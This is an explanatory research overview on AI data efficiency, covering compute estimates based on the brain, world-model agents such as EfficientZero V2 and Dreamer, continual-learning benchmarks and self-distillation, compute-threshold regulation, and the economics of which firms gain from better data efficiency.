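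In the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes RL as a way of producing data, in which the developer uses compute to find good attempts and then trains the model to reproduce them. On this view, the gains of reasoning models also came from better data. They could equally count as gains from compute, since the model writes the data itself. Either way, the developer needs a reliable grader, and the model hasn't learned more from each example.

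Suppliers of training environments often don't know how their customers use them. The founder of one such company told Epoch AI that it was hard to say whether customers used its environments for RL or to generate demonstrations for fine-tuning. So outsiders can measure how much companies spend on environments, but not how many examples or attempts each new skill took.

### How open models catch up

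Patel also argues from the small lead of the best closed models, which was about four months at the time of the June essay. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, but it can't copy the training techniques that way. Patel reasons that if secret techniques drove most of the progress, followers would take longer to catch up, so data must be the main driver.

The weak step is the assumption that copying answers transfers only the benefits of data. Suppose a leading company discovered a far more efficient learning method and used it to train a better model. The model's answers would reflect that improvement, and a follower could train on them without knowing the method. Rapid catching up therefore shows that others can easily copy a model's skills, but not how the leader obtained them. The follower could not so easily copy the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples, which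 the usual tests don't measure.

Followers may also save on research. Epoch AI notes that most research compute goes to exploration, so a competitor that knows what worked could repeat it for a fraction of the original cost. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of research compute at followers than at OpenAI. Epoch AI tested this with figures from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fits the prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence is inconclusive.

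A difference in training compute may be enough to explain a four-month lag. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so if capability depended only on compute, a leader with 1.7 times as much as another developer would be four months ahead.

Followers can buy expert data as well as copy it. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor, a data supplier, plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese model developers as customers. Any such sales would come too late to explain how these developers caught up before, but the plan suggests that Mercor expects them to want the same kind of data.

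### Whether a shortage of text has slowed progress

AI capabilities have improved faster during the period when text was supposed to become scarce. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later, which would be an alternative to the idea that AI automation caused Anthropic's speedup.

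Epoch AI found that the speed-up did not extend to WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. One explanation Epoch offers is that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. If so, progress has been fastest on the kinds of tasks developers trained models for, which is what we would expect if the gains came from better data coverage rather than more efficient learning.

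OpenAI's loss, by contrast, fell slowly between 2023 and late 2025. A text shortage, which Davidson blames for slower progress in 2025, would produce this pattern. But so would a failure to scale up training runs, or a decision to build small models that were cheap to run and focus on RL. GPT-4.5 is evidence against the idea that text had become a hard limit, because it reached a clearly lower loss in the middle of this period.

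The loss then fell fastest in 2026, although the stock of human text had grown by only a few percent. If scarce text had been the problem, OpenAI overcame it, whether through larger models, machine-written text, better data selection or more efficient learning. Scarce text may have slowed pre-training for a while, but it has not visibly slowed AI progress overall.

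## Whether a data-efficient learner would need more compute or less

If a new learner did as much calculation per token as today's models, closing the gap would cut training compute by the same factor as data. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a little over twice the compute used to train Grok 4. Training the same model on 200 million tokens would take only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips can do that much arithmetic in about three weeks, although their memory could hold only a small part of the model.

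But the learner might get more from each token by going over it many times, practising on imagined variations, or using a much larger network, all of which take more compute per token. If the data shrinks m-fold and compute per token grows r-fold, total compute changes by a factor of r/m. With a 200,000-fold cut in data, total compute would stay the same if each token took 200,000 times as much compute.

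The fixed-text experiments suggest that a data-efficient learner might need more compute. Slowrun cut the text needed twelvefold but used about 33,000 times the compute of one pass by a small model, so training on 12 times as much text would have taken hundreds or thousands of times less compute. However, the entrants had a week of computing available and little reason to use less, so the same saving in text may be possible with less compute.

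Some ways of using less data might require no extra compute. Children can explore and ask questions, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next. Gwern notes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that, in theory, a learner that chooses its own data well can improve exponentially faster than one that doesn't. But he doubts that this explains much about children, because the things they choose to look at don't seem especially informative.

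### Agents that practise in a model of their world

Games are good for measuring how much practice a learner needs, because researchers can count every moment of real play. In *EfficientZero V2*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent of the same name 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, the agent's mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. DQN, an earlier agent, needed 500 times as much play to reach a similar mean.

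EfficientZero V2 learns a small model of each game as it plays. One network turns the screen into a compact description, and another predicts how a given action will change that description and how many points it will earn. Before each move, the agent picks eight possible actions and runs 16 simulations in this model, gradually dropping the weaker candidates. It then trains its policy, the network that proposes actions, to match the result of this search.

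The agent also trains on 256 past moments for every decision it makes, so it revisits each moment about 256 times on average. Each time, it searches again with a newer version of its model, which gives it a better target to learn from than the original move did. With 16 simulations per search, this comes to roughly 4,000 simulated steps for every real one.

Total compute was still small because the networks are tiny. On a simulated walking task, the agent had 1.3 million parameters, and 100,000 training steps took 2.7 hours on a server with eight gaming GPUs.

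The averages don't show how badly EfficientZero V2 failed at some games. After two hours of play, it beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but in some others it was barely better than random. It scored about 62,000 points in Asterix to the human player's 8,500, but only 100 in Private Eye to the human's 70,000, and zero in Freeway. Knoche observes that the agent does best at fast games with frequent rewards and worst at games that require long exploration or patience.

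BBF reached a similar mean, 2.25, in the same comparison without a model of the game, though its median was only 0.92. It uses a larger network and reuses its data even more. Simulating more states does not always help. On a set of robot-control tasks, another method, TD-MPC2, scored about the same as EfficientZero V2, but it simulated 9,216 states before each decision, while EfficientZero V2 simulated 32. TD-MPC2 did nearly 800 times as much calculation per decision, although the two took about as long to train. Some of the compute that a data-efficient method uses may therefore be unnecessary.

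The Dreamer agents practise in longer imagined episodes. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Dreamer 3 was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human examples. All the Dreamer agents in that experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, or nearly two months of continuous play, while experienced human players need about 20 minutes. Larger versions of Dreamer 3 scored higher and needed less data.

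*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) set a harder condition for Dreamer 4, which had to learn to get diamonds from recorded human play alone, without playing the real game during training. The agent first learned to predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to predict what the recorded players would do and which situations earned rewards. Finally, it practised by RL inside its own predicted video, where it could try things that no recorded player had done. It became the first agent trained only on recorded play to get diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions in a row.

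Dreamer 4 used about 2,500 hours of recordings, a hundredth of the data behind an earlier OpenAI agent that it outperformed. That is still more than a year of full-time play. It used far more compute than the Atari work, training a 2-billion-parameter model on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. Once trained, the simulator runs in real time on a single GPU.

Minecraft is much simpler than an office or a hospital. Knoche points out that nobody has shown a learned simulator general enough for a language model to practise its full range of tasks in, so nobody knows how much compute one would need. For programming, there may be little need for one, because running code usually takes less compute than simulating the result and is more reliable. People plan in large steps, such as "drive to the airport", while these agents simulate one small action at a time. An agent that planned in larger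 steps might need far fewer of them.

### From the brain's calculation to a gaming GPU

Byrnes expects data and compute requirements to fall together. In a 2025 essay, he guessed that once researchers find a learning algorithm like the brain's, human-level AI would need something like one gaming GPU, even to train from scratch. He put the training compute at less than a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point was GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the guess is around 2 × 10²² FLOP. A single RTX 4090, a gaming GPU from 2022, would take more than seven years to do that at its standard speed. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s instead and finish in a couple of weeks.

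Byrnes bases his estimate in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) on the amount of calculation in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries between 0.1 and 1 signals per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each. He thinks the true requirement may be 100 times lower, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly without imitating every neuron, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator. He therefore calls 10¹⁴ FLOP per second a very conservative upper bound. An RTX 4090 graphics card does 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

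Byrnes started from Joe Carlsmith's report for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith's figures go as high as 10¹⁵ signals per second and 100 FLOP per signal, which would put the brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a thousand times Byrnes's bound. Carlsmith also warns that these methods show only that a given amount of compute is enough with the right software, which may be very hard to create. GPUs also reach their rated speed only when they multiply large, dense tables of numbers. Few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, so a GPU might perform the same number of operations much more slowly.

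If AI resembles the brain, training such a system would take a fairly small multiple of the compute needed to run it for a year. A person's brain does about 20 times as much calculation in growing up to be a 20-year-old engineer as in one year of work. Byrnes contrasts this with an estimate, extrapolated from today's language models, that the same ratio for AI would be several hundred million.

Memory is the weaker part of the case. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of learned information, the equivalent of saving 100 bits every second for 25 years. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader brought up Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes still stood by his original odds, including a 75 percent chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level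 AI at human speed.

He also conceded that a learner may need much more storage capacity than it ends up using, perhaps because it has to keep track of many hypotheses that turn out to be false. This matters more for training a system than for running it, so a finished system might fit on one graphics card even if training it required many.

### A huge network with little experience

Knoche agrees that AI could become much more data-efficient, but expects most of the improvement to come from spending more compute on each piece of data. This argument rests partly on the size of the brain, which by Knoche's count has about 150 trillion synapses, around 15 times the 10 trillion parameters rumoured for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Evolution could not easily give people more years to learn, but it could give them larger brains. The result was an enormous network trained on very little data, which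 wastes compute but learns as much as it can in a short life.

Training a very large network would take relatively little compute if the dataset were small. A model with 150 trillion parameters would need 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP for one pass over 200 million tokens, less than a two-thousandth of Grok 4's total training compute. But size alone would not make the model as data-efficient as a person, because under the scaling laws, adding parameters reduces the data needed only up to a limit.

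Combining a large network with heavy practice could use up the compute saved by training on less data. Purely as an illustration, the table applies EfficientZero V2's ratio of 4,000 imagined steps per real step to language and compares the results with the brain estimates.

| Training | Total FLOP | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
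| 5 trillion parameters, 200 million tokens | 6 × 10²¹ | 1/200,000 |
| The same, with 4,000 times the calculation per token | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1/50 |
| 150 trillion parameters, 200 million tokens | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1/7,000 |
| The same, with 4,000 times the calculation per token | 7 × 10²⁶ | 3/5 |
| Byrnes's guess for human-level AI | 2 × 10²² | 1/60,000 |
| A brain to age 20, at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²² | 1/20,000 |
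| A brain to age 20, at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1/20 |

The brain's total compute, which some forecasters use as an anchor for AI training, already includes whatever rehearsal and planning a person does. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, it is about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. So human-level data efficiency is possible with less total compute than the largest known training run used. This doesn't show that anyone can find a method that achieves it on GPUs, and today's methods mostly gain data efficiency by using more compute. The first data-efficient systems could well need a lot of compute, even if later ones need little.

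Memory requirements may be harder to reduce than arithmetic. At one byte per parameter, 150 trillion parameters would fill more than 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes discusses an objection from Jacob Cannell, who also estimated that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of memory. Byrnes replies that counting synapses overstates what a computer has to store. Each small patch of the brain's visual cortex has to learn to detect edges separately, while an artificial network can use one edge detector for the whole image. But he admits he has no equally tidy explanation for the rest of the cortex.

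### Whether imagined practice explains human learning

Byrnes's replies to Knoche's essay challenge the use of game-playing agents as a model of people. His example is AlphaZero, a board-game program that trained on 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how it learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally takes in little else at the time, so this kind of practice replaces new experience instead of adding to it.

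If this is right, people can't be getting thousands of imagined hours out of each real one, so imagined practice can't explain most of the gap. The argument could fail if the brain runs simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds that implausible. He accepts that such techniques are useful to a developer with plenty of compute and little data, but thinks they explain little about how people learn.

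The two writers disagree about self-driving cars in a similar way. Tesla's Hardware 4, the computer in many of its cars, has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion heavily compressed parameters. A human driver has over 4,000 times as many synapses. Knoche thinks this difference is a major reason the cars need so much data, since Tesla and Waymo both already train their systems in learned simulators. In the discussion, Knoche gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Byrnes doubts that size or cost has stopped anyone from building a general learner that can do this.

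Byrnes also says data efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting low compute requirements. He bases his estimate on how much calculation the brain does, so it would hold even if Knoche is right that much of the data-efficiency gap comes from unfair comparisons. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the brain does far more calculation than Byrnes thinks, or that computers can't match its efficiency.

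### Rules that work through large clusters

Governments can find large computing clusters more easily than they can find people with a new algorithm. A rule that applies to training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover Grok 4, which used many times that amount. It would not cover a system trained with Byrnes's 2 × 10²² FLOP, which is 500 times below the threshold. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system, and that knowing what the giant data centres were running would help governments only a little. Nvidia had already sold about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, apparently mostly for gaming PCs.

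Knoche concludes that rules on compute will probably stay relevant, because training a human-level system from scratch is likely to take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer GPU can provide. That minimum is not very reassuring, because a thousand RTX 4090s running at full speed for a year would do 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the example threshold. The rules would catch a system more easily if it needed much more than Knoche's minimum.

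Trained systems would remain a concern even if training were controlled. Knoche thinks a trained model might fit on a consumer GPU, although it probably couldn't improve itself much there. Byrnes expects that trained parameters will leak sooner or later and that many people could then afford to fine-tune them. If so, even a rule that covered every large training run would only delay the spread of such systems.

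The delay could still be useful. Suppose the first data-efficient system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and better methods then cut that requirement 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Villalobos and colleagues cite for today's models. The requirement would fall below 10²⁵ FLOP in five years and reach Byrnes's figure in about twelve. A rule for this period would have to count the compute used for imagined practice as well as for real data, because a rule based on the size of the training set would not cover the system even at the start.

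Large clusters would keep an advantage even if small ones were enough for human-level AI, because their owners could train larger systems or run many more copies. Byrnes is sceptical that responsible developers could use this lead to protect everyone else, because a system that can help make a pandemic can do so even if a better system exists elsewhere. He adds that powerful institutions already fail to prevent dangerous virus research.

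## Learning on the job after deployment

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters once they release it. A model can therefore work for a company for a year without gaining any lasting knowledge of its business, while a new employee improves a great deal. Continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment, would remove that difference. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where people are furthest ahead of AI. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Patel has called the lack of it a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agreed.

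Continual learning is a separate ability from data efficiency. A system could keep learning for years and still need thousands of examples to learn each new task, or it could learn from one example and forget it the next day. To learn a job as an employee does, it would need both.

### Context, notes and further training

A deployed model can already learn in context, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people can't form new long-term memories.

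Longer inputs would postpone the loss, but they require much more computation and memory. In standard models, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so the attention computation grows with the square of the input's length. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), an interview summary, reports Patel's view that going from 2 million tokens to a billion is not economically plausible without a new design. That 500-fold increase would require about 250,000 times as much attention computation. O'Neill and Partridge point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the stored record of the input also grows with its length and soon takes up more memory than the model's parameters.

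But learning one job may not take a billion tokens. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, an office worker takes in about 5 million tokens of language in a working year. Screen images and meetings would add much more.

Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that more room in the context window would not be enough. He says in-context learning can only select among ideas that the trained parameters can already represent, and a really new subject requires ideas outside that range. Davidson is more optimistic in the essay for Forethought, where he expects in-context learning to improve greatly if models can keep a record of internal "thoughts" in their context and not just words.

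A model can also write notes and look them up later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and stored notes together can replace parameter changes for most practical purposes. Notes work well for facts, such as each client's preferred invoice format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The model also has to find and reread the right note every time.

The remaining option is to train the model further on its recent work. According to the same essay, this usually either causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old abilities, or produces only tiny improvements, because a day's work contains so little useful data. Better data efficiency would help directly with the second problem, but not necessarily with the first.

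### How much models learn from a series of tasks

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 that test whether AI agents learn from earlier tasks, and adds a sixth for machine-learning research. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) covers six kinds of work, including programming, sales forecasting and poker. Each task is a series of related problems with a hidden pattern that the agent can discover only by working through them.

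In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

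A strong model might do well on such tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore ran each system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting fresh on each problem, and calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A gain of 25 percent means that experience produced a quarter of the possible improvement. The table shows seven of the twelve systems tested.

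| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which condenses older history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Keeps the whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
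| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

The researchers conclude that keeping the history works better than systems designed to manage memory. This holds for notes and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and the margins of error are several percentage points.

Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. On a task about disease studies, the best system learned almost nothing, and agents seemed to follow misleading correlations. On the first problem after the environment changed, GPT-5.4 with its full history also got almost no benefit from earlier experience. Most of its gain came from seeing more problems of the same kind.

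A score of 100 percent is not realistic, since even a perfect learner has to explore the database before it knows the layout. But these tasks are easier than a real job in one important way, because each series has only tens of problems and a model can practically keep most of the history in context. That would not be practical after a year of work. Newer models may do better, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the model's parameters.

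### Making in-context learning last

One method that does change the parameters trains a model to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher sees a task and an expert's worked example, while the student sees only the task. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities at each token of that answer toward the teacher's.

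If x is the task, c is the worked example and π gives the model's probabilities, training reduces this quantity:

D(π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Swapping the order of the two sets worked better in practice. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the model copy the expert's wording, which can change its previous behaviour a lot. Here the teacher is the same model as the student, so its answers are closer to what the student would have written anyway, and the student forgets less.

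Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answering science questions, using software tools and medical reasoning, one after another. The model learned each skill and kept the earlier ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, it began to lose each skill as soon as training on the next one started.

They also tested whether the model could learn new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. After further training to predict the next token of these articles, the model got only 9 percent of the questions completely right. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, which together were about five times as long as the articles, raised this to 80 percent. Self-distillation reached 89 percent, close to the 91 percent the original model scored when given the right article.

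These are good results, but they come from three skills and a small model. Self-distillation takes about 2.5 times the compute of ordinary fine-tuning, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that some forgetting remains. It works better in larger models, probably because they learn better in context. It was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters and seven percentage points better at 14 billion.

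The method also needs expert demonstrations, which a deployed system will often lack. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages instead of the correct answer, which is closer to how people learn at work. But neither result shows that a model can learn a new job from a few examples.

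### Learning to drive and to operate a robot

Driving is a familiar example of the gap. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast says that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 30 miles an hour, that is 600 miles. Waymo's cars have driven well over 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its driver-assistance software.

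Patel says the companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the 16 years the teenager has spent learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. People often object that the comparison leaves out those years. The check in the table assumes that a 16-year-old has been awake for about 88,000 hours.

| Human experience counted | Waymo, 200 million miles | Tesla, 10 billion miles |
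|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of practice | 330,000 times as much | 17 million times as much |
| All waking hours to age 16 | 75 times as much | 3,800 times as much |

Patel's range fits Tesla but not Waymo's real mileage, although Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. None of these ratios is very reliable. Fleet mileage counts all the driving the cars did, much of it uneventful, rather than the amount the companies needed for training. The ratios also compare different levels of skill, because a beginner with 20 hours of practice is not yet a good driver.

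The car's small computer may explain some of the difference, because it limits the size of the model, and a smaller model needs more data to reach the same loss. The corrected Chinchilla constants illustrate this effect, though for text rather than driving. To match a compute-optimal model with twice as many parameters, a small model needs about 2.5 times as much data as the larger model. To match one five times its size, it needs about 70 times as much. No amount of data is enough to match a model more than about seven times its size.

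Only the finished driving system has to fit in the car. If a very large model could learn to drive from 20 hours of practice, a company could train it in a data centre and use it to generate enough examples to train the smaller model in the car. Nobody has shown a model of any size that can learn to drive from so little practice, which supports Byrnes's view that existing learning algorithms lack something people have.

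Robots make a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the person and the AI system control the same machine. Patel says that a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for AI to do complex, open-ended tasks. Poor hardware can't explain why the person does better. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel concludes that robotics is fundamentally a problem of algorithms, not of hardware or data. But the operator has decades of practice with human hands, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the learning algorithm.

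### Learning a job from recordings

A system with human-level data efficiency could learn a job by watching one person and then trying the work under supervision. For common jobs, developers could collect far more experience than that. Davidson proposes recording 1,000 people for four months, which would capture 4,000 months of work, or about 330 years.

An AI system could learn many jobs from recordings even if it learned less efficiently than people, provided that it could learn as much from watching as from doing. If a person takes three years to become good at a job, 330 years of recordings would be enough for a system that needed about 100 times as much experience. If a person takes four months, the same amount would be enough for a system that needed about 1,000 times as much experience.

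That condition may not hold, because recordings show what other people did, not what would have happened after the system's own mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a student model did better when it practised its own answers than when it imitated answers from the same teacher, so a system would probably need some supervised practice as well as recordings.

The recordings would cover some rare events but probably miss others. Something that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times, which is more often than any one worker sees it. Something that happens once in 1,000 years of work would have only about a 28 percent chance of appearing. Because everyone records during the same four months, the recordings could also miss work that happens at other times of year, such as the end of the financial year.

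Slow feedback is harder to overcome. A manager may not know for a year whether a new hire was a good choice, and a 1,000-person recording project doesn't shorten that wait. It does produce many more results at the end of the year, which makes it easier to tell good judgement from luck.

### Pooling what copies learn

Every new accountant has to learn accounting because people can't copy what they have learned into someone else's brain, but AI systems could share what they learn. If 10,000 copies of a model each worked for a week, they would gain more than 190 years of combined experience. TBPN Digest reports Patel's argument that one model learning many jobs at once across the economy would effectively become superintelligent, even without further improvement in its algorithms.

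This depends on whether the developer can combine what the copies learn. It could collect records from all of them and train a single model, but what is right for one customer may be wrong for another. For example, one firm may count a sale when the customer signs and another when the money arrives. The combined model has to learn both rules and when to apply each, without revealing one firm's private information to the other. Merging may also spread one copy's bad habits to the rest.

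O'Neill and Partridge argue that continual learning takes more resources as the range of things a system has to remember grows, so a system that keeps learning will have to specialise. If they are right, pooling everything into one model would take a lot of resources, and many narrower models might be better. Developers might still pool general skills while keeping each customer's facts in separate notes.

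Many companies may also refuse to share their data. Davidson suggests that a model trained on one company's data could work only for that company. This would protect the company's advantage, but he notes that learning would be slower than if many firms pooled their data.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release on the assumption that customers will use the same model. If it keeps learning, after six months it is no longer the model they tested. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a talk, warns that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. If customers each trained their own copy, the developer would have thousands of different models to check.

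Shenfeld and colleagues found a harmless example of unintended learning. Their teacher model sometimes began an answer with "Based on the text", and the student model picked up the phrase even though it had been given no text. The researchers fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens during training, but a less visible habit might spread unnoticed. Further training that weakens old skills could also weaken a model's safety training. Developers could limit these risks by testing each update before using it, though this would slow learning.

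### Whether automation needs learning on the job

Patel also explains why AI companies may not need human-level data efficiency for much office work. Reading every public code repository would be a hopeless way for one person to learn programming, but a model can do it once and then use the skill in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training can be worthwhile.

Suppose it costs $10 million to collect data and train a model for one skill. That is one cent per use if the skill is used a billion times, but $10,000 per use if only one company needs it and uses it 1,000 times. Inefficient learning is therefore affordable for common tasks, but it makes automation expensive where the work differs between workplaces.

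How much work falls into each group is uncertain. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems too unusual to train for in advance. In June 2026, Patel was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028.

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, objects to this emphasis in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He thinks existing systems already count as artificial general intelligence and that continual learning, as Patel describes it, doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects researchers to solve continual learning eventually, but thinks the solution will be a new type of AI rather than a refinement of language models.

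AI companies' revenue growth gives Lambert some support, since customers are paying a great deal for models that can't learn on the job. But the best models still fall short as employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. A lack of continual learning may not be the reason, because a model can also fail through poor judgement or careless checking.

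In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described a longer-term version of the worry. Asked why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, Millidge described systems that do extremely well on everything developers train and test them for, but generalise poorly to real work and can't keep learning. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, partly because RL already produces some generalisation. If models generalise well enough, they may need much less experience of each new workplace.

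## Economic analyses of who would gain

*Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found that firms with little data would not necessarily catch up with firms that have a lot if AI systems needed much less data. Better data efficiency makes it easier to build a useful system, but large firms may earn more from the improvement.

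### Performance as a function of data

In the model, a system trained on d units of data reaches performance f(d). Tucker and colleagues assume that more data always improves performance and that, beyond some point, each extra unit helps less than the one before. They leave out the cost of compute. An improvement in data efficiency can then take two simple forms:

- f(d + c), as if every firm had received the same c extra units. This suits transfer learning, in which a system starts from what it learned on other tasks.
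- f(a × d), as if every firm's data had grown a-fold. This suits methods that get more out of each example.

Either way, a firm needs less data to reach a given performance (the paper's "access effect") and gets better performance from the same data (the "performance effect"). Both effects follow directly from the assumptions. The paper's predictions about markets and society also depend on assumptions about customers, competitors and costs, so they are less certain.

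### Two firms with different amounts of data

Suppose a system trained on d thousand examples does a fraction d/(d + 100) of its tasks correctly, and that a small firm has 10 thousand examples and a large firm has a million. The formula and numbers are invented, but they satisfy the paper's assumptions.

| Gain in data efficiency | Small firm | Large firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 90.9% | 81.8 points |
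| 10-fold | 50.0% | 99.0% | 49.0 points |
| 100-fold | 90.9% | 99.9% | 9.0 points |
| 1,000-fold | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.0 point |

If each percentage point earns either firm $1 million a year, a tenfold gain is worth $41 million a year to the small firm and $8 million to the large one. But if the large firm has ten times as many customers, each point earns it $10 million and the same tenfold gain is worth $81 million.

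The same gain in efficiency can create or end a monopoly, depending on how accurate the product must be before customers will buy it. Suppose they require it to be right at least 95 percent of the time. At first, neither firm can sell it. The large firm reaches 95 percent after a 1.9-fold gain and the small firm after a 190-fold gain, so any gain in between gives the large firm a monopoly. If customers would accept 40 percent, the large firm starts with a monopoly and loses it after a 6.7-fold gain.

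Who gains also depends on the form of the improvement. Giving each firm 90 thousand extra examples also lifts the small firm to 50 percent, but the large firm reaches only 91.6 percent. Pre-trained models that anyone can download probably act more like extra examples, so they should help small firms catch up more than a better learning method would.

### Competition and the advantage of compute

Tucker and colleagues expect large firms to benefit more than the access effect suggests, because they have more products and customers. A 5 percent rise in user engagement, for example, is worth more to a firm with more users. In a market where the firm with the best system wins all the customers, better data efficiency does not change the outcome if every firm has the same method, because the firms' ranking stays the same.

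A ceiling on performance may not help small firms catch up, because small differences in accuracy near the ceiling can be valuable. A system that is right 99 percent of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first mistake, and one that is right 99.9 percent of the time completes 999. In the two-firm example, the large firm's average run without a mistake is still about 100 times as long as the small firm's when their accuracies are almost equal.

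The assumption that everyone has the same method is doubtful today. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 but almost nothing about those of GPT-4. If only the large firm in the example had the better method, its lead would grow. If only the small firm had it, a gain of more than 100-fold would put it ahead, and matching human data efficiency could mean a far larger gain.

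Pilz and colleagues apply the same model to money spent on compute. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which let many more people afford it. The biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements, which lets them reach new capabilities first. They extend their lead if they also increase their spending faster than others.

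Neither model shows that the firms with the most compute would win if data became plentiful, because one leaves out compute and the other assumes enough data. That conclusion also requires that performance keeps improving with compute and that rivals can't get the same results with much less of it, though Byrnes expects they can.

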